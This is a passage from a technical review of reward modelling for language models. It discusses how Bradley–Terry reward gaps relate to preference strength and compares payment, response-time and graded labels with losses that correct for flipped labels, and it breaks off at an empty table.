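| 32,768 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

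With more data, the rewards approached the same target in both versions, as the theory predicts. The altered choices left a much larger error in the probabilities, and more data cannot remove all of it. A developer therefore can't conclude from stable rewards that the gaps between them match people's choice rates. Checking that requires observed choice rates, which are hard to get with one label per pair. The experiment does not show how far real preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, because the researchers introduced the departure themselves.

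### Which comparisons determine the gaps

Pukdee and colleagues find that the size of the true reward gaps, which they call margins, is one of two things that determine how well a reward model trained on limited data ranks new pairs. The model reverses a pair's order only if its error in estimating the gap is larger than the true gap, so widely separated pairs are easier to rank. When they kept the order of the synthetic rewards but spaced them evenly, which widened the smallest gaps, a model trained on few comparisons ranked pairs much more accurately. This advantage applies only to the order, since the size of a wide gap is harder to measure.

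The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons constrain the reward gaps in the test comparisons. Suppose a dataset compares A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. If the model has a separate reward for each response, adding 5 to the rewards of A and B leaves every gap in the training comparisons unchanged, but changes the gap between A and C by 5. Connectivity in this case is zero. In general, Pukdee and colleagues take each pair of reward functions that the model could represent and calculate the average squared difference between their gaps, first on the training comparisons and then on the test comparisons. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of the training average to the test average across all such pairs. Their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

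In the synthetic experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was lowest when the losing responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Choosing losing responses to increase connectivity helped only when the true gaps were already wide.

For a test on real data, the researchers trained four simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons each. Each model was a weighted sum of the embeddings from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they left unchanged. They tested all four on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses to general instructions, using new labels from a stronger reward model.

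| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus more on safety, and the models trained on them had wide margins but low connectivity to the test pairs. SHP produced narrower margins, the highest connectivity, and better accuracy than those two datasets. UltraFeedback did best overall, with wide margins and high connectivity. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test pairs came from the same source.

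The margins in this table are also far too large to be literal log-odds of human choices. A margin of 10 would mean that people make the opposite choice about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people who judge the same pair commonly disagree a quarter of the time or more. A likely reason is that each model had about 4,000 adjustable weights for 10,000 labels, enough to fit many labels individually. The models could still rank new pairs fairly well, because ranking requires only that the margins have the right sign.

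### When two responses look alike to the network

Early stopping creates another problem, because gaps do not all grow at the same speed. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of a training step depends on more than how wrong the prediction was. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final representation of a response, written h. For the weights in that sum, the size of the gradient is

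(1 − σ(Δ)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The first factor is the prediction error, the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. The second is the distance between the two representations. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit with the same two factors, assuming the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights.

The effect on the gap is even stronger. The gap is the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the two representations, so a step on the final weights widens it in proportion to the square of the distance between them. If two pairs have equal prediction errors but one pair's representations are ten times as far apart, that pair's gap initially grows a hundred times as fast. When training stops early, a pair can have a large gap partly because the network represents its two responses very differently.

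A reward model's representations of a refusal and a detailed answer to a harmful request are usually far apart, while those of a correct program and a copy with one fatal mistake are close together, even though people who notice the mistake would very clearly prefer the correct program. Xie and colleagues measured how gradients vary with this distance on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models give the better of two responses the higher reward. Among pairs with nearly the same reward gap, gradients were larger when the representations were farther apart. Of the test's four categories, Reasoning had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient.

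Their correction, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations, then multiplies the result by a running average of that distance. The researchers trained reward models from two small language models on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each. NormBT improved accuracy on Reasoning by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy over the four categories rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Some categories got slightly worse, and in one combination accuracy on Chat fell from 86.0% to 83.8%.

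Most of the additional correct rankings involved pairs with small distances, which supports Xie and colleagues' explanation. They also used one of the reward models to pick the best of up to about 400 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model, used as the standard, scored the responses picked with NormBT higher than those picked with the ordinary loss.

These tests measure whether the model ranks responses correctly, so they don't show that the corrected gaps are closer to people's preference strength. Responses can also have close representations because they are about equally good, and NormBT gives more weight to those labels too. If rewards can represent the preferences exactly, the extra weight changes how quickly training approaches the best fit, but not the fit itself. Otherwise, the extra weight changes the gaps, as collecting more comparisons of A with C did.

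## Whether choice frequency measures how much people care

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 3 means that people choose one response over the other 95% of the time. They may still care little about the difference. A reward gap could stand for any of four quantities, which are often correlated but don't have to be.

| Quantity | What it describes | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of choice | How often people choose the same response | Repeated votes on the same pair |
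| Importance | How much it matters to get one response and not the other | Asking what the difference is worth |
| Confidence | How sure a judge is of having chosen correctly | Asking for a probability |
| Reported strength | Which grade a judge gives, such as "slightly better" | A graded scale on the labelling screen |

Preference strength is closest to how much the difference between two answers matters to people, while the log-odds of their choices measure how consistently they choose one over the other. Someone might choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with a typo every time, with complete confidence, and still call it only slightly better. A patient comparing two explanations of a cancer treatment might care a great deal about the choice but be unsure which explanation is right.

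### The typo and the medical error

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar contrast to object to Bradley–Terry. One response corrects a spelling error, and another corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected response in both cases. If 99% choose it in each case, both reward gaps are 4.6, and training with a given β multiplies the odds of both corrected responses by the same factor.

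This would do little harm if training could improve every response at once. But the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, and the same weights produce the responses to all prompts, so improving the response to one prompt can worsen the response to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

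In the main example, one model corrects a medical error, while a second model has better spelling and style on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, the second model is much worse overall.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only one-or-the-other labels can always select the model the developer would prefer, however many labels it receives. In their proof, model A answers prompt 1 better and model B answers prompt 2 better. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about prompt 1 and prefers A, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers B. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm selects the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

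The proof assumes that a developer can compare any two models and has transitive preferences. It also assumes that a tiny change in a mixture of models doesn't reverse a strict preference, and that mixing each of two models with the same third model doesn't change which is better. Together, these assumptions imply that a model's value is the average reward of its responses, summed over all prompts.

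The theorem also assumes that every label matches the developer's preference, with no randomness, so it doesn't directly refute Bradley–Terry. If labels had Bradley–Terry randomness, the developer who cares more about prompt 1 would choose the worse response to it less often than the other developer would, and we could tell the two developers apart with enough comparisons.

In the random-utility model, how often people choose one response over another depends on the difference in reward divided by the spread of the random disturbance. Suppose a typo lowers the reward by 0.2 with a spread of 0.04, and a medical error lowers it by 100 with a spread of 20. People will avoid both errors equally often, because both ratios are 5. Bradley–Terry assumes the same spread for every pair, so it gives both errors the same reward gap. If the spread can differ between prompts, two developers with different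 priorities can produce the same data, even with random choices. Comparing responses to the same prompt can't show whether the spread differs between prompts.

### What Bradley–Terry can still recover

The best defense of Bradley–Terry is that people also compare responses with different faults. Suppose a medical question has three answers: a safe answer, the same answer with a typo, and a dangerous answer without typos. People choose the safe answer over each of the others 99% of the time, which on its own would make the two faults look equally bad. But they also choose the safe answer with a typo over the dangerous one 99% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the safe answer's best-fitting reward is 3.9 higher than that of the answer with a typo and 7.8 higher than that of the dangerous one.

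More comparisons like this could measure the difference better. If people were evenly split between the dangerous answer and a safe answer with twenty typos, the medical error would lower the reward as much as twenty typos. A network that represents such faults the same way across prompts can apply what it learns from one prompt to others.

A simulation in *ResponseRank* supports this reply. The paper tests whether a reward model has learned the sizes of differences by taking many random pairs and correlating the absolute estimated gap with the absolute true gap. This measure, the Pearson distance correlation, is 0 if the model has learned nothing about size and 1 if the relationship is perfectly linear. It ignores whether the model ranks the pairs correctly. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 0.53 when trained on choices from judges who never erred. Those choices had no randomness,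 so the model must have learned about size by fitting one smooth reward function to many comparisons at once.

*ResponseRank* also points out that choice frequency fails as a measure of how much people care when the data never compare two kinds of response, such as poems and code. Whitfill and Slocum's objection is strongest here, because nobody is asked to choose between a program with a bug and a poem with a bad rhyme.

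A developer could also aim to give as many users as possible the response they would choose. Vote shares would then be the right thing to measure, and a typo that bothers everyone slightly should produce a large reward gap. Whitfill and Slocum assume instead that the developer wants the greatest total value.

### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the size of the difference directly by asking labellers, for each pair, the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, which economists call their willingness to pay. The advantage over a five-point scale is that a $5 difference is five times as large as a $1 difference, provided that each extra dollar matters equally to the labeller.

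The payments cover more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and the public voting site Chatbot Arena. The five labellers reported that the extra question made each item take about 6–10% longer. One of them valued a proper list of data structures at 6.34 over a reply that contained only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. A slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" got 0.13.

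To train on these answers, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with (Δ − w)², where w is the payment and Δ is computed from DPO's implied rewards. On held-out pairs, the resulting model's squared error was 55.92% lower than that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the choices alone.

Predicting payments favours the model trained on them, which also minimised the same squared error that the test used. The DPO model was trained without payments, and its gaps are in log-odds, so it could get the relative size of every difference right and still do badly because its units were wrong. For training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry rewards, which should reduce this problem. A fairer test would first find the best conversion from DPO's gaps to payments, or would compare only how the models rank the pairs by importance.

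The test also uses the payments as the true measure of how much labellers care. The payments were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Labellers also valued answers to other people's questions, so a healthy labeller may put a low price on good medical advice. On a small shared set, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also any real difference in how much the labellers care.

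As further evidence against Bradley–Terry, they report that the payments are more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry describes the random variation in judgements of a single pair. The payments come from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution also depends on how much the true differences vary.

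Three further experiments tested how using the payments in training affects the resulting model. In the first, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (both count as right if the labeller had no overall preference). This is the best evidence for the payments, because the methods were judged against labellers' preferences between whole models. But DPO was limited in this setup. Each prompt had one label and training could adjust only the mixture of the two models, so DPO amounted to counting which model won more prompts, while the payment method amounted to adding up the payments.

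The second experiment was a simulation in which a reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Training on exact reward gaps gave a 50% higher average score than DPO, which was trained only on which response had the higher reward. DPO's labels again had no randomness, so they contained no choice frequencies.

In the third, Whitfill and Slocum trained a chat model on the real payments. It ranked 51.6% of held-out pairs as the labellers had, compared with 51.1% for DPO, so both were barely better than chance. When pairs with larger payments counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payment model did better than DPO on pairs that differed in substance and worse on those that differed in style. It also won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 3.8% for DPO. The accuracy figures depended heavily on β: at 0.01 they were 65% for payments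 and 50% for DPO, but at 0.25 both were 34%, which is worse than chance. Because the results are so unstable, they are weak evidence that payments help in ordinary training.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, and a labelling screen can easily record how long they take. Psychologists explain the connection with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches one of two thresholds. On average, the evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the reward gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, point out that this model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry. The model also predicts the average decision time, excluding the time needed to read the options.

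| Reward gap Δ (log-odds) | Choose the better response | Average decision time (even choice = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Widening the reward gap between two options from 6 to 8 raises the share of choices going to the better one by about a fifth of a percentage point, which would take thousands of votes to detect, but it shortens the average decision by a quarter. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error in rewards estimated from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that using response times as well reduces this growth to polynomial. Their method needs an estimate of the average response time for each pair, and they designed the loss so that small errors in that estimate have almost no effect on the learned rewards.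 They tested the method on synthetic data and on preferences between images.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to a reward model that has to adapt to a new person from a few example comparisons, without retraining. It proves that choices alone are not always enough for this adaptation and that adding response times can make it possible.

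But response times don't resolve the objection about the typo. In the drift-diffusion model, the speed of the drift determines both the choice and the response time, so response times measure the same quantity more precisely. A typo that everyone spots at once leads to fast, nearly unanimous choices. If the medical error takes careful reading to find, response times would make the typo look like the more important fault.

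### Ranking comparisons by strength

Real response times also depend on reading speed and the length of the responses. *ResponseRank* therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator. Within each group, it trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the comparisons that people decided faster. The method can also use any other signal of preference strength instead of time.

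Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model gives the faster one a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1. The method adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0, which always belongs at the bottom. It then fills the places in the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining comparisons with probabilities proportional to e^Δ. The correct order has a probability of

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 49%

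If the two gaps were swapped, the probability would be 22%. Training maximises the probability of the correct order, which rewards making the gaps positive and making them larger for faster decisions. The loss for a group with only one comparison is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The researchers tested this on synthetic datasets with only 50 training comparisons each and simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. The method needed 61–83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry. With all the data, it raised the distance correlation from 0.53 to 0.68 when choices followed Bradley–Terry, and from 0.50 to 0.56 when both choices and response times followed the noisier drift-diffusion model. Shuffling the response times lowered the correlation to 0.23–0.27, below the 0.50–0.53 achieved without them.

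They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, each with four human annotations. For each pair, they used one annotation as the label and tried several signals of preference strength. The table gives average RewardBench 2 scores over 30 runs.

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
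| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| Annotator's own grade ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Using annotators' own grades gave an improvement of 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did no better than a random order. MultiPref's recorded times include the time annotators spent grading and justifying their choices. For a typical annotator, recorded time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts but only −0.08 with agreement.

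Agreement worked best, but it required more judgements. It matched Bradley–Terry's score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgements instead of one, so it took about 2.8 times as many judgements in total. Agreement is also mainly another measure of consistency, although the researchers counted a "slight" preference as half a "clear" one. RewardBench 2, like the tests of NormBT, checks only the ranking of responses, not the size of the gaps between them.

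### Graded labels

Developers can also train on grades of preference strength, where annotators give them, instead of reducing them to choices. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators grade each pair of responses in HelpSteer2 by whether one was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option of a tie. Agreement on these grades was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs whose grades were widely scattered or whose average showed almost no preference. Agreement then rose to 0.88, as one would expect after removing disagreements.

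They compared three losses, with a grade m of 1, 2 or 3:

- ordinary: −log σ(Δ)
- margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- scaled: −m × log σ(Δ)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, pushes for a wider gap when the grade is higher. The scaled loss counts a "much better" grade as three votes. If ten people grade the same pair and eight prefer the first response, the best-fitting gaps are as follows.

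| Grade from the eight | Grade from the two | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Slightly better | 1.39 | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| Much better | Much better | 1.39 | 4.10 | 1.39 |
| Slightly better | Much better | 1.39 | 2.11 | 0.29 |
| Much better | Slightly better | 1.39 | 4.11 | 2.48 |

With the margin loss, the gap depends mostly on the majority's grade, and strong objections from two people barely change it. With the scaled loss, strong objections change the gap a lot, but a pair that everyone grades "much better" gets the same gap as one that everyone grades "slightly better". The log-odds of people's choices are 1.39 throughout the table. None of the margin loss's gaps there equals this value, and the scaled loss's gap equals it only when both sides give the same grade.

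Reward models trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 91.5% on RewardBench with the ordinary loss, 91.5% with the margin loss and 92.7% with the scaled loss. Those trained from a model that had already learned from helpfulness ratings scored 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. The corresponding versions of DPO scored between 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a difference well within the margin of error.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each grade into a probability z and use the loss

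−z × log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) × log σ(−Δ)

One suggestion is to tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The best-fitting reward gap for that label is then ln 3, or about 1.10. This keeps the gap in log-odds, but only by redefining the grade as the share of people who prefer the response. An annotator who followed the instruction would have to give the highest grade to a response that only corrects a typo, because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version.

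In experiments by Liu, Pan and colleagues, finer grades raised the RewardBench accuracy of a small Llama model from 76.7% with two levels to 80.2% with three (the third being a tie) and 81.0% with five. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with either three or five levels. These gains are larger than those on HelpSteer2-Preference, but the researchers generated the labels from another reward model, so that the average grade always matched the true probability, and real annotators may not be so well calibrated.

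Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose all these margins, weights and probabilities by hand. Their method learns from the data which reward gaps each grade covers. If "slightly better" covered gaps from 0 to 2, a pair that everyone graded "slightly better" would get a gap of about 1. Graded labels can therefore separate the typo from the medical error. But a gap of 1 also implies that 27% of people would choose the response with the typo, when almost nobody would. A single reward gap can't represent both how consistently people choose and how strong they say the preference is.

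Afsharrad and colleagues compared their main version with the margin, scaled and probability losses on two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. It had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations. In a more direct test, predicting the grades themselves, it came within one grade on 72.5% of held-out pairs. The best of the other methods managed 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted grade boundaries to those models' gaps. They also report that the pairs it ranked wrongly had an average gap of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. That may partly reflect a difference in units, because their method penalises large boundaries and so keeps all gaps small.

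### What each signal costs

| Signal | Extra cost | Closest to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-or-the-other choice | None | Consistency | A trivial fault that everyone notices gets a large gap |
| Response time | Almost none | Consistency | Long texts and slow readers look like weak preferences |
| Agreement | Several judgements per pair | Consistency | A few votes distinguish only a few levels, and a trivial fault can be unanimous |
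| Graded label | A little thought per item | Reported strength | People use the grades differently, and the developer often chooses what they are worth |
| Stated payment | About 6–10% more time per item | Importance | The payments are hypothetical, and labellers may undervalue help they don't need |

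## How mislabelled comparisons shrink the estimated gap, and how losses correct for it

A flipped label, such as a click on the wrong answer, usually adds a vote for the response that most people reject. Flips therefore shrink estimated gaps, large ones much more than small ones, so a different β cannot undo the effect. One of the most common losses designed to allow for flips makes the shrinkage worse, and the losses that remove it work only if the developer knows the flip rate.

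### The flip formula

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a true gap of Δ over the Zuma answer, and every label has the same probability ε of being a flip. A record in favour of Ramaphosa can arise in two ways. Either the judge chooses Ramaphosa and the label stays as it is, which has a probability of (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or the judge chooses Zuma and the label flips, which has a probability of ε(1 − σ(Δ)). Adding the two gives

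P(Ramaphosa recorded as chosen) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

A reward model trained with the ordinary loss learns this probability instead of σ(Δ), and it estimates the gap as the log-odds of this probability. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same for DPO in *ROPO*. If the true gap is 3, judges choose Ramaphosa 95.3% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, only 77.2% of the records favour Ramaphosa, and the estimated gap falls to 1.22.

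| True gap | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | ε = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

A flip rate of ε multiplies small gaps by about 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 when ε is 20%. However strong the preference, at least a share ε of the records will favour the worse response, so the estimated gap cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.6 even when ε is only 1%. The margins of about 10 that Pukdee and colleagues measured would require fewer than one flip in 22,000 labels, which is another reason to think their models had memorised labels.

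As long as ε is below one half, the better response still wins most of the recorded comparisons, so the order within each pair is preserved. But the flipped labels distort the relative sizes of the gaps. At a flip rate of 20%, true gaps of 3 and 1 are estimated as 1.22 and 0.57, which reduces the ratio between them from 3 to 2.1.

Flips also stop gaps from adding up. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 3, so A leads C by 4. With 20% flips, the recorded log-odds are 0.57, 1.22 and 1.32. The first two add up to 1.79, not 1.32, so no three rewards can match all three log-odds. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives gaps of 0.45, 1.06 and 1.50. Each gap is therefore wrong by a slightly different amount than in the table, even though the judges' own choices followed Bradley–Terry exactly.

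### Disagreement is not an error rate

To use these corrections, a developer needs to know how many labels are flipped. The rate at which judges disagree is not enough to determine this, because choice randomness also produces disagreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all their pairs were alike, a reward gap of 1.6 with no wrong labels would produce this agreement rate. So would a flip rate of 16% with no choice randomness, or many combinations of the two, such as 10% flips with a gap of 2.4.

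The table shows this calculation for other agreement rates. It includes Wu's (2026) experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, in which 50 people recruited online compared responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

| Who agreed | Agreement | Gap if no label is wrong | Flip rate if choices have no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's participants with HH-RLHF's labels | 56.1% | 0.7 | 33% |
| Anthropic's researchers with crowd workers | 63% | 1.1 | 25% |
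| OpenAI's researchers, hardest summaries | 65% | 1.2 | 23% |
| InstructGPT's labellers | 72.6% | 1.6 | 16% |
| OpenAI's researchers, easiest summaries | 80% | 2.1 | 11% |

The two rows on summaries show that a constant rate of flipped labels cannot fully explain the disagreement. If people disagreed only because they sometimes clicked on the wrong summary, and did so equally often on every pair, they would agree as often on hard pairs as on easy ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a different task, sorting texts into categories. Language models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on the texts that also divided people. Random slips would not be concentrated on the same texts. Ambiguity in those texts would explain the pattern, but they could also be clear but hard, making everyone more likely to make a mistake.

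The design of the labelling screen can also affect how often people agree. In *TaP* (2025), people compared pairs of responses to 300 prompts and could declare a tie. They agreed nearly 80% of the time, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. The responses and instructions also differed, so the tie option may not account for all of the improvement.

Researchers often report disagreement between judges as if it were error. Liang and colleagues cite several studies for "preference noise" of 20–40%, the same range you get by subtracting agreement rates of 60–80% from 100%. But even when every disagreement comes from a flipped label, the disagreement rate overstates the flip rate, because either judge could have made the mistake. If two judges each flip 16% of their labels independently, they disagree 27% of the time.

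*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation that drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model without adding any flips. Of these labels, 33.6% favoured the response with the lower reward. Counting them as errors would suggest a flip rate of about a third when the actual rate is zero.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated noise ratios with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which seem unlikely given a trained model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random flips, no reward model could match more than 61% of its held-out labels. Wu trained a reward model with only 86 million parameters on HH-RLHF, and it matched more than 61% of the held-out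 labels even after Wu had deliberately flipped 30% of the training labels. Most of the labels Cleanlab flagged in HH-RLHF are therefore more likely to come from close calls, or from pairs on which people differ, than from wrong clicks.

### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

Flipping labels deliberately avoids this confusion, because the researchers know how many flips they have added. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, using four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. After they flipped 30% of the training labels, the reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. The models kept 93–95% on UltraFeedback, which was among the most resistant datasets, and 79–93% on HH-RLHF, which was the least resistant. Accuracy generally held up until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

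The flip formula explains most of this, since accuracy depends only on the order of the two rewards. The probabilities that the reward models gave to the better response changed much more, moving towards 50% as Shen and colleagues added flips. At a flip rate of 30%, a fully fitted model would give no response more than a 70% chance.

When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's labels, the calibration error (the average difference between predicted and actual choice rates) fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was presumably overconfident, so shrinking its gaps brought its predictions closer to the actual rates on average. But the shrinkage also compresses the difference between strong and weak preferences, so the gaps do not become a better measure of preference strength.

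Afsharrad and colleagues also found that accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced 25% of their reward model's graded labels at random. Its average score on RewardBench dropped from 84.3% to 80.4%.

Wu measured the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses directly, using all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for the 86-million-parameter model, and flipping about 33% halved it for a model with 2 billion parameters.

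According to the flip formula, a flip rate of 15% halves a true gap of 3, a rate of 23.5% halves a true gap of 1, and no gap should need a rate above 25% to be halved. The smaller model's results match this and the larger model's do not. The formula describes a model fitted perfectly to unlimited data, but Wu's models were trained for a single pass through the training set, so their gaps also depended on how training proceeded.

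Wu's other measurements suggest that the models lost confidence without learning the opposite preferences. The share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with no added flips to almost zero at 50% flips, while the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not rise. The correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% flips. Wu interprets this as a sign that the reward model relies more on superficial features when the labels are less informative about quality.

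Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps left Wu's reward signal largely intact, while flipping the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. The second test is harsher than ordinary human error, because Wu reversed every label on the selected pairs, whereas a judge who cannot tell two responses apart picks the worse one half the time.

### Label smoothing shrinks the gap again

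A common response to noisy labels is to stop treating them as certain. Label smoothing with a rate of ε replaces the ordinary loss with

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the estimated gap of the recorded winner over the recorded loser. With a rate of 0.2, each record counts as 80% of a vote for the response it favours and 20% of a vote for the other. Chowdhury and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues used this loss for reward models, and that it also exists for DPO under the name conservative DPO.

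Smoothing has the same effect as adding more flips, so it does not correct for them. In the example with a true gap of 3, flips reduced Ramaphosa's share of the records from 95.3% to 77.2%. Smoothing at 0.2 applies the flip formula a second time, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.772 = 66.3%. The estimated gap falls from 1.22 to 0.68.

Smoothing does keep gaps from growing without limit. If a network memorises the only label on a pair, smoothing at 0.2 stops the gap at 1.39, which is a reasonable safeguard against memorisation. But it doesn't help recover the true gap, and with clean labels it would shrink a well-estimated gap of 3 to 1.22.

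### Two losses that can recover the true gap

Chowdhury and colleagues propose a loss that subtracts the expected effect of the flips. Write L for the ordinary loss on the label as recorded and L′ for the ordinary loss on the reversed label. Their loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the judge chose Ramaphosa and the reward model gives Ramaphosa a lead of 3. The ordinary loss would be 0.05 on the correct label and 3.05 on a flipped one. With ε at 0.2, the new loss is −0.95 if the label is correct and 4.05 if it is flipped. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05, which is the ordinary loss on the correct label. Chowdhury and colleagues call the loss unbiased for this reason. With enough data, minimising it gives the same rewards as clean labels would. In the example, the estimated gap returns from 1.22 to 3.

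There is an older approach that leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. The reward model still computes σ(Δ), but the loss compares the record with the probability of that record after flips:

−log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)]

This is the noisy-label likelihood. Christiano and colleagues in effect used this loss with an ε of 0.05 when they allowed for random answers. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), a paper on classifying images, calls this approach forward correction and calls subtracting the expected errors backward correction.

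The noisy-label likelihood is a consistent estimator of the gap, meaning that its estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. Its average loss is lowest when the predicted share of records matches the actual share. In the example, this means 0.2 + 0.6σ(Δ) = 0.772, and the only solution is Δ = 3. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves consistency in general, even for flip rates that differ between pairs, provided that the rates are known and none of them is exactly one half. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this likelihood as biased. They are right that its average value differs from the ordinary loss on clean labels, and that the log-odds of the noisy records differ from those of the judges' choices, but neither difference prevents it from recovering the right rewards, which are what a developer needs.

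For a single pair with many votes, the two losses give the same estimate. They can differ when no set of rewards fits the preferences exactly. In the earlier example with 80% preferences for A over B, B over C and A over C, the best fit to clean labels puts A's reward 0.97 above B's. With 20% of labels flipped, the unbiased loss still gives 0.97 but the noisy-label likelihood gives 1.07, so the unbiased loss has an advantage, though a small one here.

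The noisy-label likelihood works better when data are limited. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the estimated gap towards the recorded choice when ε is 0.2.

| Probability the model gives the recorded choice | Ordinary loss | Smoothing | Unbiased loss | Noisy-label likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
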